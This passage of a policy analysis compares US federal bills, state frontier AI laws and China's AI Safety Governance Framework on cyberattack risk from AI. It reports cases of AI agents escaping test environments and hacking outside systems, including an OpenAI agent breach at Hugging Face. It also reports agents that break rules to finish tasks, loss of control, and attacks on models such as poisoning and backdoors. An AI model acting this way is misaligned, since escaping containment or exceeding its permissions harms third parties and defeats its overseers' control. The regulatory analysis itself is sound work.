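The reporting duty applies to every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act adds duties in two tiers. Both tiers count a developer's affiliates, and a developer falls into a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test.

| Developer | Revenue over the past three years | AI development spending over the past three years | Main added duties |
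|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly outside audit, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed organization at least every six months |

The June draft used annual revenue alone, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million. Adding a spending test makes sense, because AI companies often spend far more than they earn. But because a developer must meet both tests, one that spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion would avoid the six-monthly assessments. A research company that spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would not count as a large developer, however well its models could hack.

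A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in training efficiency, although these are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a developer matched today's best hacking models with a tenth of 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring its model under the law.

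### Licensed assessors and a cost-benefit test

For very large developers, the bill relies on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that Commerce would license. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. The bill does not specify a cyber test, so one organization could use capture-the-flag challenges and another a simulated corporate network, as long as Commerce approved both plans.

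The assessor judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's anticipated benefits. The probability and size of both the risk and the benefits matter. For example, a 2% chance of an attack costing $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which would be acceptable if the model saved defenders $3 billion by finding flaws in their software.

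The calculation suits cyberattacks better than most dangers, because the same skills help attackers and defenders. But the definition also counts benefits outside cybersecurity, so a model worth $100 billion to the economy for writing code and designing drugs could pass with a much larger chance of a disastrous attack than a specialized security tool could.

An assessor that finds a problem recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for missing reports or refusing access, but it does not directly fine them for rejecting the recommendations. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

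### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. The use of export controls against Anthropic in June had shown how officials might improvise such a power. The FRONTIER Act sets out a procedure:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the order can come first.
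2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order for 90 days, which is renewable if the facts at that time still justify it.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

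The condition for an order is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable chance of harm, so read literally, the risk must be present or impending but the harm need not be close. A model that could already help someone build a devastating cyber weapon might qualify before anyone had tried to build one. On that reading, the section works much like a capability trigger, although it doesn't set a test score.

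An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe the security concern in some detail, which Anthropic says the June directive did not do. The order would also have to state what would end the restriction. The bill would forbid any other federal action, including by the president, that restricts a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to cite a different reason, such as access by foreigners.

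The protection is weakest while an order is provisional, because no court could review it until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. Anthropic began restoring access to its models after 19 days, so a provisional order of that length would have ended before a judge could consider it. The orders would also do little about published weights, because they bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not unrelated people who run their own copies.

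Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed emergency shutdown orders in a separate bill the same month.

### The dispute over preemption

The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. Trahan's office listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would "federalize". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the Illinois law would survive, but the sponsors' account is more reliable and fits the title of the draft's section on state laws.

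Supporters of preemption argue that a developer should not have to follow many different rules about the same model. Definitions of an incident and reporting deadlines already differ, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a "patchwork". Opponents thought the states would give up too much. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. The White House, meanwhile, was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

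The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to three subjects, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Trahan's office. But the new clause has no end date.

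Its wording is also unclear. It stops states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new because they predate the bill, but the sponsors' aim of a uniform standard suggests that they meant to displace those duties.

On cyberattack risk, the exchange would at first have strengthened regulation, because the FRONTIER Act covers help with cyber weapons and losses of control that injure no one, and SB 53 covers neither. Later, it would have limited states that wanted to go further. In August OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models still in testing, and the federal bill would probably have blocked any new reporting duty of that kind. A state might still have been able to require developers to keep such models contained, because direct safety duties are not among the three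 subjects.

### The later bills

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, responded to the Hugging Face breach by seeking a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July bill requires a developer to report a loss of control but has no specific rule on isolating a model during a test. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

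Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that it keeps the independent verification organizations and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. That makes it less prescriptive than the other two main bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. Obernolte, a Republican who wanted a uniform standard, is not a sponsor of the new version, possibly because it drops preemption. Trahan has said that they are still talking.

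Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." She called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy welcomed the room it left for Utah's own safeguards.

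Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Testing before internal use would cover prototypes that developers never plan to sell. Such testing alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, so the evaluators would also need secure test environments.

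The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a runaway agent broke into a company's servers, the company could presumably sue without waiting for a regulator to decide whether the event was catastrophic. The rule applies less clearly to criminal misuse, because a model that writes malware for a gang is doing what its user intended. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which no earlier bill had tried to do.

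The bill would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this timing the bill's biggest problem. The delay is especially long for cyberattack risk, because models' hacking abilities improve within months.

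## State laws and bills modeled on California's SB 53

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so the binding US rules on catastrophic cyberattack risk are state laws, which share most of their wording. California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if a model could carry it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the harm could exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. Illinois enacted the same clause in July 2026, and a Massachusetts bill copies it. Michigan's bill also covers attacks in which a model assists a person.

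### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House did not amend the bill, so Governor JB Pritzker signed the Senate's text into law on July 6.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, with the same clause on unsupervised cyberattacks and thresholds for casualties and damage. The act also copies California's developer thresholds of 10^26 training operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in annual revenue.

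The act defines "property", "deploy" and "person", but not "cyberattack". Destroyed data should count as damage to property, as in California, but a fall in a company's share price does not. If an unsupervised attack destroyed data worth $400 million and the victim's market value then fell by $3 billion, the damage would still be below the threshold.

The enacted text of Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CSIS instead lists SB 315 as having California's 15-day deadline, a figure that may come from an earlier Illinois bill, SB 3261.

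The shorter deadline helps only if an incident is reportable, and SB 315 uses California's narrow list of reportable incidents. If another company's agents caused a breach like the one OpenAI's agents caused at Hugging Face, Illinois officials could decide, as a California official did, that it fell below the reporting threshold.

The main addition is a mandatory independent audit, the first in any state's frontier AI law. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor can see unredacted documents but cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

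*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a developer's safety framework treats a model as dangerous only if it completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in eight of ten attempts. The auditor would check whether the developer followed this rule, but would not have to judge whether three successes should have been enough to treat the model as dangerous.

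Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start a year later. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles licensing, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its models' capabilities. Penalties for breaking the act's main rules reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

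### Michigan HB 4668

Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among its critical risks. CSIS groups the bill with others that cover cyberattacks with limited human control, but the bill's item on cyberattacks does not require human control to be limited. The words "limited human intervention" appear only in a separate item on crimes.

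HB 4668 could apply to an attack that a criminal directs with a model's help, which SB 315 does not cover. When a person inflicts the harm, HB 4668 counts it only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely." A model would probably meet this uplift test if it found a software flaw and wrote the exploit for someone who could do neither, but not if it only tidied up a professional's code.

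The casualty threshold is higher than in Illinois, at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, while the damage threshold is the same. The bill also chooses developers differently. It has no threshold for training computation or revenue, and instead applies to a developer that has:

- trained a foundation model using computing power worth at least $5 million; and
- used at least $100 million worth of computing power on one or more foundation models in the past 12 months.

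Both amounts are based on the market price of cloud computing. CSIS thinks the $5 million test may have been aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. The test would also cover many models below 10^26 operations. For example, a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would take a single Nvidia A100 chip about 26.5 million hours at top speed, which would cost about $53 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the developer spent another $47 million on other models that year, HB 4668 would cover it, but SB 315 would not. Neither bill would cover a company that spent $60 million in total on one model, even if that model was excellent at hacking.

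Michigan's bill handles unreleased models better than its counterparts. A developer would have to publish a report on its risk assessments every 90 days. If the assessment had changed since the previous report, the new one would have to describe the capabilities of whichever model would be most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not." That could include a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would also require yearly audits and let the attorney general ask a court to stop activities that present an imminent critical risk.

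HB 4668 sets no deadline for reporting incidents and lets each developer decide which ones to report and to whom. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, consider the bill closer to the original version of New York's RAISE Act than to California's law. According to LegiList's *HB 4668*, the bill was still in committee in March 2026. Its start date was January 1, 2026.

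### Massachusetts S. 2630 and the economic development bill

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), or S. 2630, is the closest copy of SB 53. It has the same cyberattack clause, thresholds and list of incidents, and it also leaves "cyberattack" undefined. It includes a counterpart to CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, called "MassCompute". Developers would report incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.

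In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate moved the AI rules into a much larger bill. It passed the bill just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). An amendment in the Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) made the rules far stricter than California's. Large developers would have to publish a report on catastrophic risk at least every 180 days, undergo a yearly audit, and have outsiders evaluate their models for each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days.

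These evaluators would study the models, whereas the Illinois auditors check compliance. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and publish whether they disagreed with the developer's view of the risk. Cyberattack falls within one of the categories, so an evaluator would have to assess whether a model could carry out a devastating attack unsupervised. But the amendment did not change the definition of catastrophic risk, so the evaluator would not have to assess how much the model helps human hackers.

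Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about the Massachusetts proposal. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that Anthropic called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI wanted the state to follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the attacks lawmakers fear.

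That warning is less convincing because the amendment does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation, or pass one, before releasing a model. It schedules evaluations by the calendar and by the publication of risk reports. According to Ryan, the state also could not use the findings to halt AI development. Frequent evaluations could still take up the time of staff who would otherwise prepare a release.

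The House passed its version of the economic development bill with no frontier AI rules, and a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported that the talks were still stalled on December 3. If the chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027, the bill lapses.

### Two other Illinois bills, SB 3444 and SB 3261

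Before Illinois passed SB 315, its legislature considered SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under that bill, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

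The bill listed only two ways a critical harm could come about, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human committed it. It did not list cyberattack, but an unsupervised cyberattack would probably have fallen into the second category, because breaking into computers is a crime. Developers could meet the bill's conditions partly by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate their models, and the bill gave cyber risk as one example of what the agency might assess.

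The definition in SB 3444 determined which harms developers would not be liable for, so a broad definition would have helped them. If a model had carried out a $2 billion attack by itself, a developer that met the bill's conditions would have been protected. If a criminal had directed the same attack with the model's help, the attack might have fallen outside the definition, and the victims could still have sued the developer under ordinary law.

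OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic backed an opposing bill, Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that April. SB 3444 did not become law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, or SB 3261, also failed. It combined California's cyberattack clause with duties to protect children who use chatbots, and it would have banned large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." Its list of reportable incidents was also broader, and included a loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived anyone. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under that wording than under SB 315.

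### Frontier bills in other states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. Connecticut and Virginia passed narrower measures. Connecticut's protects whistleblowers at AI developers (WSGR Data Advisor), and Virginia's deals with independent verification organizations (Steptoe, 2026), the kind of private assessor that the federal FRONTIER Act would license.

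Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe bills in Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) also covered whistleblowers. The Minnesota bill that track.mn summarizes would have let people harmed by AI sue for damages.

| State | Bill | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Whistleblowers, with the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds | Enacted |
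| Virginia | HB 797 and SB 384 | Independent verification organizations | Enacted |
| Minnesota | HF 4532 | "Critical harm" from AI models | Not enacted |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Catastrophic risk and child safety | Not enacted |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Catastrophic risk and child safety | Not enacted |
| Utah | HB 286 | Catastrophic risk, child safety and whistleblowers | Not enacted |
| Vermont | H.341 | Foundation models and automated decisions | Not enacted |

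### Why the wording is so uniform

The simplest explanation for why these laws and bills resemble SB 53 is that other states copied it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write of a "Sacramento effect", named after California's capital. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that a later amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law. In Massachusetts, *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have added the same California text to the House's economic development bill, but the House passed the bill without it.

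OpenAI has also campaigned for a common standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported in May 2026 that, with Congress deadlocked, the company planned to persuade a "critical mass" of states to pass laws the industry could accept, which would together amount to a national policy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, called the plan "reverse federalism." Two months later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the California, New York and Illinois laws as progress toward a common baseline.

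AI companies sometimes support stricter laws than they have to. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that mandatory audits did not make it into the California and New York laws, and that an influential party's sudden change of position helped the Illinois bill. OpenAI, which had backed the liability shield in April, endorsed SB 315 with its audits in May. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had pushed for stricter rules, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. But the audits suit large developers fairly well, because they hold each developer to standards it writes itself.

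CSIS adds that many people and organizations worked on several sets of rules. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, and the same few companies commented on all of them. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the report that preceded SB 53 and helped lead work on the EU's Code of Practice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and then chaired another group working on the European code.

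Shared advisers help explain why so many rules rely on safety frameworks and risk assessments, but they do not explain the narrow cyberattack clause. Copying is a better explanation for the clause, because the European code involved some of the same people but makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable without a billion-dollar loss.

### Copied gaps and lower costs

A state that copies the clause also copies its gaps, including the undefined term "cyberattack" and the omission of attacks that a human directs. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave Illinois a good reason to reconsider the wording, but the clause was unchanged when the state Senate voted on SB 315 six weeks later.

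Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* argues that the template these state laws share may suit the largest developers but still affects smaller companies, including startups, that build on their models.

Supporters reply that uniform laws cost less to follow. A developer can write one safety framework, assess one list of dangers and send nearly the same documents to each state. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate nationwide. Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion."

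This is a good argument for common forms and procedures, but a weaker one for keeping the narrow definition. Reporting deadlines already differ, and a developer can meet them all by meeting the shortest. Developers could handle a broader definition similarly. If Michigan passed its bill, covered developers would have to pay for extra testing to assess how much their models help human hackers, but they could reuse that assessment in every state.

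Copied laws are also harder to correct, because an amendment in California does not change the law in Illinois. S. 2630 provides for a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk. SB 315 requires an annual report that can recommend any change to the act, but the first is not due until January 2029.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It also urged Massachusetts to follow the Illinois law, which requires developers to report a breach by such a model only under the same narrow conditions. If California agreed, Illinois would have to amend its law to keep the two states' rules the same.

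## Cyberattack misuse in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help and those that a model carries out by itself. US state laws treat the two differently. The framework requires no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for either, but it is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

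The framework has had three versions in three years. All of them divide AI risks by where they come from.

| Version | Released | Risk categories | Main additions on cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 9, 2024 | Inherent, application | Misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and design of cyber weapons |
| 2.0 | September 15, 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | Criminals training "malicious models" from open-source ones |
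| 3.0 | September 14, 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | A separate group of cybersecurity risks, including attacks that AI agents start by themselves |

### A guidance document from a standards committee

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, produced the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare version 2.0 to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in the United States, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

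Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" and suggests that yearly updates let the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence without passing new binding rules. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when supervising AI products. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to take the framework seriously, even though nobody can fine them solely for breaking it.

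Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic, partly because the regulator released version 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. Some features suggest that it is also meant for foreign governments. TC260 publishes it in English as well as Chinese, and presents version 1.0 as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on cyberattack are more likely to lead to Chinese standards than to an international agreement.

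### Where version 1.0 places cyberattack

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. Half are inherent risks, which come from AI's models and algorithms, its data, and the systems it runs on. The other half are application risks, which come from how people use AI and fall into four groups: cyberspace, the real world, cognition (which includes propaganda) and ethics.

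Cyberattacks carried out with AI appear in two of these groups. The item in the cyberspace group covers using AI to automate attacks or make them more efficient. Its examples are:

- finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- cracking passwords;
- generating malicious code;
- sending phishing emails;
- scanning networks; and
- social engineering.

The AI Safety Governance Framework states that all of these "lower the threshold for cyberattacks" and make defense harder. This concern is about uplift, and it includes ordinary crime. The item clearly covers a gang that uses a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails, although the cyber example in Executive Order 14110 probably would not have.

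The second item, in the real-world group under misuse of dual-use technologies, lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, followed by "cyber weapons" that can attack a wide range of targets. Its wording is close to that of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed ten months earlier. The order referred to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation," and the framework's official English text has "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting." Both also mention making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to obtain. TC260's drafters had very likely read the order. The framework uses this language only to describe a danger, whereas the order used it to help define which models were "dual-use foundation models."

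The two items overlap, because the same exploit could be a criminal's tool or part of a cyber weapon. The framework recommends different measures for each item but does not explain how to tell them apart.

### What version 1.0 recommends against misuse

A table at the end of version 1.0 matches every risk to technical countermeasures. For misuse in cyberattacks, it lists only one, a security mechanism to stop anyone from interfering with the model while it runs, so that its outputs stay reliable. This protects the model but does little for the people its users attack. A criminal who asks a chatbot for ransomware and gets it has not interfered with the model. The measure might help against jailbreaks if a manipulative prompt counts as interference, but only if the developer has trained the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks.

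The measures for cyber weapons are more useful. Providers should limit a service to what its users need, remove features that people might abuse, and improve their ability to trace how customers end up using a system. For example, a company that sells a customer service bot could prevent it from running code.

The framework's passage on tracing names only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as examples of high-risk uses, and its advice to exclude sensitive material from training data gives the same four examples. The framework does not explain why it leaves out cyber weapons. One likely reason is that descriptions of software flaws appear throughout ordinary programming material, and defenders need models that understand them. Removing everything useful to a hacker would also make a model worse at fixing software.

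Version 1.0 gives separate guidelines to developers, service providers and users. Developers should test their models regularly, including in sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely), and write detailed reports on any safety and security problems. The guidelines do not include measuring how well a model can hack, so a developer could follow them without running a test like those CAISI uses.

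Service providers have the most relevant duties. They should monitor risks in real time, and their contracts should let them cut off customers who misuse a product. They should also promptly report security incidents and vulnerabilities "detected in AI system operations" to the authorities. Unlike California's SB 53, the guideline sets no minimum damage for reporting. But it may not cover a customer who uses an AI service that is working normally to break into a shop's computers, because the incident would be in the shop's system, not the provider's.

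The AI Safety Governance Framework's advice to users is mostly about protecting themselves from cyberattacks. It advises government departments and operators of critical infrastructure to use multi-factor authentication, back up their data, audit their AI systems and keep those systems under human control. It advises members of the public to be aware that using AI products can expose them to cyberattacks.

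### Attacks on AI systems

Version 1.0 pays more attention to attacks on AI than to attacks carried out with it. At least six of the 13 inherent risks involve an attacker who:

- steals or alters a model's parameters;
- designs inputs that make the model fail;
- poisons its training data;
- extracts private data;
- exploits flaws or backdoors in development tools; or
- wastes or hijacks computing resources.

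This emphasis is natural for a committee that usually works on protecting computer systems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," so the framework's title does not separate the two as clearly as its English translation might suggest.

The difference matters for regulation because it affects developers' incentives. If someone poisons the data behind a hospital's diagnostic model, the hospital suffers and the developer may lose a customer, so both have reasons to prevent it. But the developer may lose very little if a gang uses its chatbot to shut down the hospital's network. Regulation is therefore more necessary in the second case, for which version 1.0 has the weaker countermeasure.

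An attack on an AI system can also be a step toward an attack that uses one. For example, someone who steals a model's weights can then use the copy to write malware.

### What changed in version 2.0

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says version 2.0 kept the structure of the first and added a third category, derivative risks. These are wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 also had this category, but the 2024 text has only two. Version 2.0 also replaced the separate guidelines for developers, providers and users with guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, including checks on third-party tools before deployment and logging during operation. Logs could help investigators trace a cyberattack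 to the account that requested it.

The most important addition in version 2.0 for cyberattack misuse is its discussion of open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from these models. Version 2.0 warns that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" A criminal could download a model, fine-tune it on malware and run it privately. Most of the measures in version 1.0 would not work in that case, because no provider would be monitoring the conversations or able to close the account.

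Version 2.0's countermeasure to this problem is to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from open-source and foundation models to products built on them, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This measure deals with flaws that developers pass on by accident rather than changes that criminals make on purpose. The gap is particularly serious for China because many of its leading models are open-weight, including the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models that CAISI tested for hacking ability.

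Version 1.0 already covered weapon misuse and loss of control, but version 2.0 covers them in more depth. It warns that terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Excluding dangerous material from the training data would not prevent this.

Version 2.0 addresses loss of control by recommending that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch could stop a runaway agent on its developer's servers, but not a copy of an open-weight model on a criminal's computer.

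Neither Sheehan and Singer nor SESEC lists cyberattack among the main changes in version 2.0 of the framework. Sheehan and Singer also say it is hard to tell how the Communist Party ranks the framework's nearly 30 risks. The main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change.

### Grading a model with strong cyber skills

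Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems but gave no method. Version 2.0 grades risk by a system's application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

Suppose three organizations use the same open-weight model. It hacks about as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which can occasionally complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The grades below are illustrative, not official.

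| Use | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small software company checks its own code for flaws | Low stakes | High | One company | Moderate |
| A public assistant answers questions and runs code | Mixed | High | 50 million users | Considerable or major |
| An agent helps to control a power grid | Critical infrastructure | High | One operator with millions of customers | Major or extremely serious |

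The model has the same hacking ability in all three cases, but its grades differ because it is used differently. Training compute does not affect the grades. If the developer had used 3 × 10^26 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, the model would have crossed California's compute threshold, but its grades would be the same as long as it behaved the same way.

The grades also don't depend on a set number of casualties or sum of money. If the most costly foreseeable attack on the grid would cause $1.1 billion in damage instead of $900 million, it would cross the threshold in SB 53. A Chinese regulator might well consider the larger loss more serious, but passing a particular figure would not in itself change the grade.

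The framework has come closest to setting a compute threshold in version 1.0, which recommends registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach "a certain threshold" but does not specify what it is.

Grading risk by use works fairly well for accidents. A power company learns that it should be more careful than a software company, and an energy regulator can judge better than an AI developer what would happen if the grid failed. Grading by use works badly for misuse, because a gang that downloads the model will not tell anyone what it plans to do. Grading by scale would treat the gang's copy as a small application because it has only a handful of users, although the gang might use it to attack thousands of companies.

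Of the framework's criteria, only the level of intelligence describes the model itself, and it doesn't measure hacking ability. A modest model fine-tuned on exploits might score low on intelligence and still be dangerous. Executive Order 14409 takes the opposite approach, with a classified test that measures hacking ability regardless of what the model is for.

Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic," and say that regulators in each sector are meant to adapt it. A banking regulator and an energy regulator could therefore grade similar systems differently. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal national standard on grading, which could reduce such differences. In January 2026 its secretariat also circulated a draft guide to AI application security, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), whose drafters included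 Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business and two of China's largest banks. Judging by their titles, the standard and the guide both concern applications of AI, not frontier models as a category.

### Version 3.0 and autonomous attacks

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework at the opening of Cybersecurity Week on September 14, 2026. The state news site 新华网 reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) that the drafters had updated the framework's risk classification and adjusted its countermeasures but kept its basic logic. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI is reshaping the balance between attack and defense by making cyberattacks much more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent.

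The new version has a separate group of application risks for AI's effect on cybersecurity. One is the spread of attack capability, since people can now direct complex attacks in everyday language and might build and distribute autonomous cyber weapons. This extends version 1.0's concern about uplift and covers the human attackers whom SB 53 leaves out.

TC260 also warns that defenses are falling behind. Traditional security software relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, so it may fail against an attacker that keeps changing its methods. TC260 adds that AI's uneven development could upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The catastrophic risk definitions in US bills concern the harm an attack does, not a general weakening of defenses.

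The group also includes attacks that an agent starts by itself. An agent with a legitimate task might break the rules to complete it, form an intention to attack, and break into a computer system with no malicious person involved. In serious cases, this could cause a widespread incident without warning.

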